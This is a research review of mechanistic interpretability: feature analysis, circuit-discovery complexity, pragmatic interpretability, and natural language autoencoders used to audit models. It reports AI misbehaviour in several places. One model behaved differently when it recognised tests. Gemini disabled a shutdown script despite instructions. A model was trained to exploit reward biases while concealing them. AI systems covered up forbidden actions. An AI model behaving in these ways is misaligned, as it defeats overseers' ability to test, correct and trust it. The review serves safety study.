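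This matters for safety because a system can pursue a goal that no part of it represents. A bacterium behaves as if it were trying to reproduce but has no internal symbol for reproduction. A language model might likewise deceive people without having a deception feature, and a developer who searched a complete dictionary of the model's features and found no such feature would wrongly conclude that the model was honest.

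Smith shows that this could happen, but not that it does in language models. He would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. AlphaZero's engineers also wrote its search procedure, so they can explain a chess move in another way, by describing how the search works. Tacit computation would therefore make a list of features incomplete, but it would not make the model impossible to understand. Smith thinks features can still show that a model represents something worrying, though they cannot guarantee that it has no other way of doing harm.

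### Holism about meaning

A counter in a computer program makes sense only as part of that program. Holists about language similarly think that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) argues that language models fit this picture because they place words with similar meanings close together. A word's exact position doesn't matter. Two models with different numbers of dimensions capture the same meaning for a word to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both.

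Grindrod denies that SAE features are parts of a word's meaning. An SAE rebuilds activations by adding features together, so it may seem that "king" gets its meaning from a combination of features such as masculine, royal and leader, each with a meaning of its own. Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many of the columns would be identical, and someone could use them to rebuild many different words, but the columns would not be units of meaning.

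Grindrod also examined the features active on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. Four features in Bricken and colleagues' small model made a noticeable contribution. One responds to forms of "grow", one to words ending in "-ing", one to words that predict "me" or "myself", and one to verbs that involve the body. The "grow" feature supplies nearly all of the word's meaning, so the four features hardly split that meaning into parts. In a random sample of 25 features from one of Google's Gemma models, Grindrod found topics as specific as video compression standards and pilot credentials, which don't look like the basic ingredients of other meanings. He chose the "growing" example because few features were active, which should have favoured the view he rejects. Still, one word and 25 labels are a small sample.

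Grindrod concludes that SAE features are not plausible basic parts of word meanings. He treats them as further items in the same web of relations as words, so holism still holds, provided that the features are countable. This condition is a problem because features are directions in a continuous space, and between any two directions there is always another. Grindrod relies on the intuition that nothing meaningful lies halfway between a feature for salt and one for air conditioning. That is plausible for this pair, but he concedes that some meanings, such as "tall", seem to vary continuously.

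The paper is about how words get their meanings, not whether people can understand language models. A feature analyst could accept all of it. If Grindrod is right, a list of labels leaves out the relations between features. Researchers can record some of those relations, such as which features lie close together and which influence one another. They can also learn what a feature does by intervening on it, whether or not it is a basic unit of meaning.

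A stronger kind of holism, in which a feature's role depends on everything else active at the time, would be a more serious problem for feature analysis, because a label could be right in one context and wrong in another. Smith saw signs of this in small language models. Some features marked whether a noun was singular or plural in the circuit he was studying, but seemed to have a narrower role in the texts that activated them most strongly. If features do work this way, researchers would need to describe a feature's role separately for each circuit it belongs to.

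### Complexity and the charge of reductionism

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) object to trying to understand models from their small parts upwards. They classify large AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly connected components produce behaviour that a few of them would not. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. People often cannot explain their own choices either, and a driver may pick one parking space over the next for no reason that anyone could state.

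Hendrycks and Hiscott's most specific argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind is probably too short to capture an advanced model's behaviour. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation would take up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If so short a text were enough, developers could presumably have built a far simpler model. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

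This argument gives good reason to doubt that a short text could reproduce everything a model does, but explanations rarely have to do that. "It chose the move with the best score after looking 20 moves ahead" explains a chess program's move without giving enough detail to reproduce the program's play. An explanation of one answer can also leave out most of the model, since Tigges and colleagues' experiment suggests that most neurons matter little on any given token.

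Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger argument when they warn that a short explanation leaves out exceptions. Much of a model's complexity may exist to handle cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the cases that matter for safety. But the same objection applies to the alternative they favour, representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. This method finds patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them. A single pattern for honesty is also a highly compressed summary, and it too could miss the unusual cases.

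Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reply that looking for mechanisms is not reductionist in the way critics such as Hendrycks and Hiscott suppose, so interpretability researchers can reasonably dismiss the charge. Philosophers of science define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon, and the parts can be of any size. A neuroscientist may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step in one mechanism, then explain the firing itself by how channels in the cell's membrane open and close. Neither level is more real, and researchers choose between them according to what they want to explain.

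The reply succeeds against the weather comparison, because meteorologists explain storms by mechanisms such as air masses and fronts without referring to molecules. Representation engineering could also contribute to a mechanistic explanation if researchers showed how its patterns produce behaviour. However, the reply doesn't resolve the worry about length, because a language model may have no level at which its parts are few and simple enough for a person to follow. It also weakens the claim that features are the one true set of parts, since Williams and colleagues expect different ways of dividing a model to suit different purposes.

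### The cost of finding circuits

Even if a model contains circuits that people could understand, researchers still have to find them. They can't check every possible circuit, since a network of 10,000 neurons contains about 3 × 10³³ different sets of ten neurons. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines whether a cleverer method could always find such circuits quickly. In the paper's basic task, a researcher must decide, for a given network and one input, whether some circuit of at most a given size produces the same output as the full network.

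They proved that this task is at least as hard as the clique problem, which asks whether a town contains k people who all know one another. Their proof turns any such town into a neural network, with one neuron for each person and one for each pair of acquaintances. A pair's neuron is active only if the neurons of both people are active. The output neuron switches on only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are active, which is the number of pairs among k people. Together with one input neuron and one output neuron, the smallest circuit that could work has

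k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2

neurons, or 212 for a group of 20. A circuit of that size reproduces the output only if its k people all know one another. Any fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find cliques fast.

The claim that no such method exists rests on unproven assumptions. For the general task, the assumption is P ≠ NP, which means that some problems can't be solved fast even though a proposed solution is easy to check. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If P ≠ NP, the clique problem has no fast method.

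A researcher might hope to escape by looking only for small circuits. The running time could then be

f(k) · nᶜ

where k is the circuit's size, n is the network's size and c is a constant. The search would get much slower as circuits grew, but would remain manageable in large networks. Adolfi and colleagues rule this out even for networks with only four layers. Here they assume FPT ≠ W[1], which amounts to saying that the clique problem has no method of this kind.

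Neither result depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that AI refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard problem about whether a logical formula can be true, takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI published its refutation on 26 October with a computer-checked proof, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports. Anthropic also announced a refutation by its own AI, as The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports. OpenAI's algorithm runs in less than exponential time but is not fast in the sense above, so P versus NP remains open, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains.

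The refutation indirectly affects the result about small circuits. The reference article *Exponential time hypothesis* explains that the hypothesis implied FPT ≠ W[1]. Researchers can no longer use the hypothesis to support that assumption, although the assumption may still be true.

If both assumptions hold, no method can quickly find the smallest circuit in every possible network. But trained networks may be much easier to search than the ones in the proof, which exist only to encode cliques. Training a neural network is also hard in the worst case, but developers do it routinely. The proofs cover simple layered networks without the attention mechanism that language models use, and they concern the smallest circuit, which researchers may not need. Adolfi and colleagues show that a fast method exists for a relaxed version of the task. They also point out that a network with many working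 circuits may be easier to search, but that the circuits are then competing explanations.

Researchers already find circuits using methods without guarantees. *MechRL* (2026) describes a program that learned to remove connections from a model while preserving a chosen behaviour. It found circuits for twelve behaviours, then for others not included in its training, without a new search for each. Such methods can find a useful circuit that may be neither the smallest nor the only one. They can also be unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which rewording the prompts markedly changed the circuits one method found, even though the behaviour was the same. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to add provable guarantees.

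### Reliability in safety-critical use

Ronge and colleagues think understanding may be the wrong goal for safety, though they do not argue that it is impossible. In their tests of an open-weight Llama model, some features had misleading labels and some had unexpected effects when steered. They hold that even a few easily found failures are cause for concern if people want to use a method where failure is dangerous. They acknowledge that they lacked the resources to test a representative sample, so their examples cannot show how common such failures are.

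A few counterexamples refute the claim that labels or steering can always be trusted, but they don't rule out using a smaller set of features that have each passed thorough tests. Those tests would have to be large, however. To be 95 percent confident that a feature fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 prompts of a given kind, a team would need to try about 3,000 random prompts of that kind without a failure. Even that would not protect against an attacker who searched for the exceptions.

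Ronge and colleagues want researchers to focus less on which inputs activate a feature and more on how the feature affects the output. Anthropic's results support this. When its researchers switched off features in Claude 3 Sonnet, estimates of a feature's influence on the output predicted the effect much better than the strength of its activation did. Ronge and colleagues compare their approach to drug approval, where regulators require evidence of benefits and side effects across many patients but not a full account of how the drug works. They also cite the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that when doctors don't fully understand causes, careful tests of accuracy and reliability should come before demands for explanation.

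The drug comparison is a good reason to demand systematic tests, but a weaker reason to put understanding second. Unlike a drug, a language model may detect signs of a test and behave differently, so excellent test results could still be a poor guide to how it behaves in use. Researchers who suspected this would have reason to look inside the model, even with tools too unreliable to certify it as safe.

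## The case for useful tools without a complete explanation

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent on Anthropic's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model had become much better at recognising tests (evaluation awareness), and it behaved well when it recognised one. A team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 percent.

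Lindsey's team did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) use the case to argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the problems it solves. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how the model behaves outside tests, and subtracting one direction gave Anthropic a better idea of that.

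### Sparse autoencoders and ordinary probes

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind came to this view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They had measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but the team could not tell what a lower error meant for understanding a model, or how low it had to be. They learned far more by trying SAEs on practical tasks.

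One such task was detecting a concept that the researcher already had in mind. The standard tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one known property from activations. A common type takes an activation h and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

where p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant c. An SAE probe does the same with the SAE's code in place of h, and may use only a few features. The team expected that a classifier built from a few understandable features would cope better with texts unlike its training examples. For the most part, it did not. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing a model's knowledge of a chosen subject.

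Kantamneni and colleagues got a similar result in a large comparison, summarised in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025). Kantamneni's team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, at the last token of each text, and compared them with probes trained on an SAE's codes. Their baselines included the formula above, known as logistic regression, as well as nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks. They also tried the tasks with few examples, with one answer much rarer than the other, and with some wrong labels. The SAE codes added no predictive power in any of these settings.

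Peng and colleagues suspect that SAE codes hold less information than the activations, since SAEs rebuild activations imperfectly. That can't be the whole reason, because rearranging information can help a simple classifier even if it adds none. With 20 labelled examples, an ordinary probe still has thousands of weights to set, while a single feature that matched the concept would be enough. SAEs should therefore have helped most when examples were scarce, but they did not help there either.

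Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on a smaller Gemma model, and four simpler methods detected them better than SAEs did. One of the four just asked a language model whether the concept was in the text, without using activations. Prompting also beat SAEs at steering. DeepMind's team gave SAE research lower priority in 2025. It still considered the technique useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

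### Finding concepts nobody asked about

All of these tasks start from a concept that the researcher can already name. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody thought to look for. For example, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines and looked for features that predicted how much engagement each headline got. The candidate features included protests, economic inequality and "how to" instructions, none of which the researchers had specified. A probe cannot produce such a list, because someone has to choose its concept first.

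DeepMind's researchers largely agree. They credit SAEs with showing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and with helping to uncover a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. Once they know what they want to study, they prefer to build a dataset for it.

Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after most of the results were in, so it was bound to fit them. A new discovery task would be a fairer test. Anthropic ran one in 2026, when it compared SAEs with a newer tool for auditing a model.

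### DeepMind gives up on complete reverse-engineering

Nanda and colleagues announced in a post on 1 December 2025 that they had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Lewis Smith, who had criticised the strong feature hypothesis the year before, co-wrote the post. The podcast host Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

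Nanda and colleagues can't rule out that near-complete understanding of models would be achievable with more time. But it still seems far off to them, while partial understanding has already been useful. AI has also advanced quickly enough that researchers can now study, in real models, safety problems that were hypothetical a few years ago.

Their projects now start from a problem that matters for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. The researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that stands in for the problem, and first try the methods that take the least effort. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it could finish. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.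 This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. The team confirmed this without examining any activations. When they added to the prompt that shutdown came before everything else, Gemini always complied.

Proxy tasks can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that works only when a model openly reasons that it should lie. The detector would get a perfect score on a test of such cases but miss a model that deceived people more carefully.

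One reader objected that nobody can predict how a great discovery will be useful, and imagined Newton or Darwin accepting only plans that would produce useful results within ten years. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and wants some of the field to continue it. But it thinks too many researchers choose such work because they enjoy it, and recommends checking after about two weeks whether a line of research is making progress.

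### The case for keeping the ambitious goal

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, thinks full understanding is still worth pursuing. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program with print statements, each of which reveals a little about what the program is doing. A debugger shows the program's internal state directly, and programmers who start using one often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects this direct view to matter most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that is secretly pursuing its own goals might behave exactly like an honest one whenever someone is watching.

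Gao also expects future AI to differ a lot from current models. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they won't know when it is about to stop working. A reader of the post added that a model trained to stop setting off a warning tool may learn to hide whatever set it off. Developers who understood the cause could fix it directly.

Gao thinks there are good ways to measure progress towards full understanding, although DeepMind's team had complained that this is hard. One is to replace a model's activations with values predicted from an explanation, as Tigges and colleagues later did for single neurons, and see whether the model still performs well. Doing this for a whole model would be much harder, because errors in each layer would affect the next. Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures.

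As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits for behaviours of similar complexity. The first, from 2022, contained more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, and each head had 64 channels. A more recent circuit from OpenAI needs only about six channels and neurons, and a person can often fully understand such a circuit in a day. But OpenAI found it in a model it had trained from scratch to have few connections. Gao guesses that the method will extend to existing models.

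Like Hendrycks and Hiscott, another reader thought a large model is too detailed for anyone to understand fully. Even to answer one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. This reader saw little difference between pragmatic interpretability and work that aims only to get better evidence than simpler methods provide.

Research into how networks work has led to useful inventions. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. Their discovery helped researchers design better versions of another type of network. This supports Gao's case for curiosity, although the researchers needed to understand only one small part of a language model.

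### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction a year after DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prefers work that is likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside some basic research. Lindsey published the update on 3 December 2026, seven weeks after Cammarata's essay revived hopes of reading networks neuron by neuron.

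One reason for the change is that developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning, which DeepMind had relied on in its shutdown investigation. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has to find out why and explain it publicly, and the answer often depends on what was happening inside the model.

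These reasons don't imply that full decomposition has failed. They make it less urgent for a company that already has incidents to investigate.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published a tool suited to both of these jobs that does not use a dictionary of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method structured like a sparse autoencoder, but with ordinary text in place of the code. Kantamneni also led the earlier comparison in which SAEs failed to improve on ordinary probes.

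A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks it to describe a vector, and the researchers insert the activation where the numbers for one token would normally go. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs. The second model, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to produce the original activation. Training makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

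loss = ‖h − R(t)‖²

where h is the activation, t is the text and R(t) is the reconstructor's output.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore first have Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to write these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the descriptions.

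After this preparation, the descriptions from Opus are no longer needed. The verbalizer writes its own texts, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write ones that lead to a good reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from the same texts and activations at the same time. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from changing its writing too much.

The team scores an NLA by the fraction of variance explained:

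1 − (average loss) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means that it is always exactly right. The scores were about 0.3 to 0.4 after the preparation and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training, so the texts still miss a substantial part of what distinguishes one activation from another.

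These texts helped Anthropic find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and Opus replied in Russian. The NLA's texts referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". These results made them suspect a mistake in the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

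### An audit of a model with a hidden motive

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs could help an AI agent audit a model when the agent didn't know what was wrong with it. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive. They first trained it on documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

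The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model. The researchers varied whether the agent could also use an NLA, use an SAE or search the model's training data. To succeed, the agent's report had to establish that the model had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that it put chocolate in its recipes. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two researchers had adjusted until the grades it produced matched their own on 22 reports.

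| Training data the agent could search | Adding an NLA | Adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the hidden motive | No reliable improvement |
| Only the initial training text, with the made-up documents | No benefit, since search alone worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All of it | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

Agents with access to all the training data did worse than those with only the initial text. They seemed to assume that the problem came from later training, and mostly searched there. The NLA helped agents connect the model's odd habits to a common cause, but did not help them find significantly more of the habits.

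Auditing is a discovery task, so this result counts against the idea that SAEs are generally good at discovery. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the concept that connected the biases. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the made-up documents. This time Anthropic trained both tools on general text, so the SAE had little chance to learn a concept that was rare in that text.

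However, the NLA had an advantage because its two models started as copies of the audited model, whose weights already contained information from the made-up documents. A company auditing its own model can legitimately use that advantage, but it makes the test a poor comparison of how well the two methods read the same activations. The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers used one just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained NLAs on a later layer, the texts mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor without that earlier work might have chosen the wrong layer and missed the motive.

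### Is the text an explanation?

NLA training doesn't reward text for being readable or true. In some early runs without the descriptions from Opus, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. So a text can allow good reconstruction without explaining anything to a person.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the finished NLAs' texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the reconstructor uses the ordinary meaning of the text rather than a hidden code.

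But many of the texts' specific claims are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA produced a text describing a reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage did not mention. Claims about a passage's general subject were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

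False details may survive because the reconstructor needs only a clue to the activation. If the verbalizer often names that source when an activation concerns Korean history, the reconstructor can learn to associate the name with Korean history. This would fit the team's finding that deleting a false but related claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one.

Claims about a model's internal state are much harder to check than claims about a passage, which a reader can compare with the passage itself. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 declined an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. It didn't mention a test, but the NLA's texts described the scenario as feeling constructed. To find out whether such texts can be trusted, Anthropic compared 16 sets of evaluations with ordinary use. The team sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation if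 the text for any of them mentioned evaluation. They counted 4 percent of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5 percent of conversations in 10 of the 16 evaluation sets. In seven of those 10 sets, Opus never mentioned a test in its own output.

Making the prompts more realistic generally reduced the count. We would expect this if the texts reflect Opus's recognition of tests, but also if the verbalizer itself guesses that a contrived scenario is a test. Subtracting an evaluation-awareness direction from the activations also reduced the count, which is stronger evidence that the texts depend on something in the model.

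The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. A probe has much less capacity to do this. Astral Codex Ten points out that the verbalizer is itself a black box, and that using a copy of a model to check whether the original is plotting has an obvious weakness. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that NLAs fail both as a way to understand models and as a practical tool, because nobody can trace the text to a particular part of an activation.

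The Russian replies show why this goes too far. The researchers got an idea from the NLA and confirmed it in the training data. False leads are tolerable in an investigation if there is another way to check them. They are a bigger problem for automatic monitoring, where an alarm may require action before anyone can investigate. NLAs also take too much computation to monitor everything a model does, since the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. The team considers it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

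Even a completely accurate text would describe only what an activation contains, not how the model produced or used it. For example, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. This gave the team something to look for, but they needed an attribution graph to show that the earlier answer had influenced the output more strongly than the calculator's result.

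### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers can also train a model on existing explanations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used results from existing interpretability methods to train models to describe what activates a feature and to predict how replacing an internal activation or removing part of the prompt would change the output. They wanted to know whether models have "privileged access", meaning that a model can explain itself better than another model can.

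For the feature task, several models were trained to explain Llama-3.1-8B. A language model then compared these explainers' descriptions with existing labels for features they had not seen in training. Descriptions of whole activations were also tested, and were scored by how well they predicted the model's activity on text. A perfect score on either test would be 100.

| Method for explaining Llama-3.1-8B | Match with feature labels | Score on whole activations |
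|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained, with activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than the much larger 70B model explained it, especially on whole activations. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B. The advantage therefore seems to come from similarity between the explainer and the target, even when they are different models. The 70B model's activations have a different number of entries, so the 8B model's activations had to be converted before the 70B model could use them, which may also account for part of the difference. Starting with a random conversion, instead of first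 aligning the two models' activations, lowered the 70B model's score on feature labels from 74.1 to 63.9.

An explainer trained on automated labels may also learn their mistakes, and a high score for matching the labels would not reveal this. NLAs avoid this problem because their main training doesn't need correct descriptions, but there are also no correct answers to check their claims against.

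Asking specific questions creates other problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their verbalizers to answer questions about activations and found that simply rewording the questions could raise or lower scores by about 10 percent. The questions also gave the models material for false answers. One model, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

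The prediction tasks in Li and colleagues' study are easier to check. If an explainer predicts that removing a hint from the prompt will change the model's answer from B to C, a researcher can test this by removing the hint.

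## What an explanation of a model must do

Suppose a language model is given "Every morning before work she drinks a cup of" and continues with "coffee". A researcher could predict this word, detect a representation of coffee in the model's activations, or make the model produce "tea" instead, without knowing why it produced "coffee". Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what else an explanation must provide, and their accounts set different standards for feature analysis.

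### Five accounts of one answer

Carl Hempel held that people explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, give the example of a flagpole, whose height implies the length of its shadow when combined with the angle of the sun and the laws of trigonometry. The output "coffee" is also easy to deduce, because the weights and the prompt determine the probability of every next token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a full record of the computation is a formal proof of the output. But this deduction does not meet Hempel's requirement, because one model's weights are not a general law.

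Deduction also has two well-known weaknesses as an account of explanation. Someone can deduce a flagpole's height from its shadow, although the shadow does not explain the height. A deduction also remains valid if someone adds irrelevant facts, such as the weather, so a deduction of the answer "coffee" could include thousands of irrelevant features.

In James Woodward's account, a fact is irrelevant to an explanation if changing it would not have changed the outcome. A feature therefore helps to explain the answer "coffee" if changing that feature alone would change the answer or its probability. Suppose the model gives "coffee" a probability of 60 percent. If switching off one feature lowers this to 15 percent, the feature made a difference. If the probability stays at 60 percent, the feature probably made no difference, unless another part of the model compensated for its loss.

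Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver held that an explanation should describe a mechanism, made up of entities (the parts), activities (what the parts do) and their organisation. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) applies this account to neural networks. If a model predicts "coffee", the explanation might be that attention heads move information from "morning" and "drinks" to the last token, that features for hot drinks become active there, and that the final layer turns their activity into a high probability for "coffee". The explanation would not have to describe the transistors in the chip, because researchers can stop at parts that their field already understands well enough.

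The numbers in a network are less obviously parts than heart valves are. Rabiza treats neurons as mathematical abstractions of the physical hardware but acknowledges that the issue deserves a longer discussion.

Philip Kitcher argued that explanations increase understanding by showing that many different phenomena follow the same pattern. By this standard, an account of why a model writes "coffee" would be better if the same parts also explained why it writes "tea" after "a pot of" and "bread" after "a loaf of". Separate accounts for each phrase, even if all were correct, would be closer to a catalogue.

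Bas van Fraassen thought an explanation had to answer a particular person's question, so no single explanation of a model's output would be best for everyone. "Why did the model say 'coffee'?" can mean why it chose coffee over tea, why it named a drink at all, or why it answered in English. The word "morning" in the prompt may help explain why the model chose coffee over tea, but it does little to explain why the model answered in English.

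Researchers can combine these accounts. Schuster and Boge treat unification and context as general conditions on explanations, not as separate types of explanation. A researcher can look for a mechanism, test its parts by intervening on them, and check whether the resulting explanation covers other cases and answers the question someone asked. Most feature analysis looks for mechanisms and tests them by intervention. It fits Hempel's account much less well, because researchers know few laws that hold for all language models.

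### Four conditions and two kinds of faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability:

| Condition | Requirement | An account of "coffee" that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It explains the network, not the software around it | "The program drew 'coffee' at random from the likely words." |
| Ontic | The parts it names really exist in the network | "The model followed a decision tree", if it contains no such tree |
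| Causal-mechanistic | It gives an unbroken chain of causes from input to output | "Models usually say 'coffee' in sentences about mornings." |
| Falsifiable | A test could show that it is wrong | "The model picked the most suitable word." |

An explanation must give more than a general law to meet the causal-mechanistic condition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a metal rod that expands when heated. The law "all metals expand when heated" covers the rod, but a causal-mechanistic explanation would add that the atoms vibrate more, which increases the average space between them.

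The conditions define what belongs to the field, but a method can be useful without meeting them. The text that a natural language autoencoder produces fails the causal-mechanistic condition, yet such text helped Anthropic find a fault in its training data. The model-level condition can also exclude the most important cause of a behavior. If an assistant orders coffee because a search tool returned an old shopping list, the network's features explain only how it processed the list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that their kind of explanation may not be enough for systems that combine a model with tools or other models.

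They also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. More exactly, the explanation predicts an activation sᵢ at each layer i, and it is explanatorily faithful over a given set of inputs to the extent that each sᵢ is close to the model's real activation xᵢ.

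An explanation can match a network's outputs and still misdescribe how the network computes them. Suppose a tiny network adds 1 to a number and then doubles the result, and a researcher explains that it doubles the number and then adds 2. The two procedures always give the same output, but their steps are different. For an input of 3, both end at 8, but the network's middle value is 4 and the explanation predicts 6. Intervening on the network also exposes the error. If the researcher raises the middle value by 1, the output rises by 2, while the explanation predicts a rise of 1.

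The same problem can arise when a model outputs "coffee". The model might have completed the common phrase "cup of coffee", or it might have combined "morning" and "work" to arrive at a drink with caffeine. Both explanations predict the output. Changing the prompt would help to distinguish them, but two different processes can give the same output on every prompt anyone tries.

However, explanatory faithfulness is not enough for understanding. The full record of a computation matches the model at every layer, but a person can learn almost nothing from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to compress what they explain in a way that helps people understand it. They note that a zip file compresses data but doesn't help people understand it.

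Ayonrinde and Jaburi also assume that people can understand the concepts a model uses, an assumption they call explanatory optimism. Its strong form covers everything important to a model's behaviour, and its weak form covers most of it. If models relied heavily on concepts that nobody could translate into human terms, a faithful explanation might exist but be useless to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form, and they say a good argument against the weak one should make researchers reconsider the whole project.

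### Choosing between explanations

Two explanations can meet all four conditions and still conflict. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that each looked valid but contradicted each other. To help researchers choose in such cases, they collect "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

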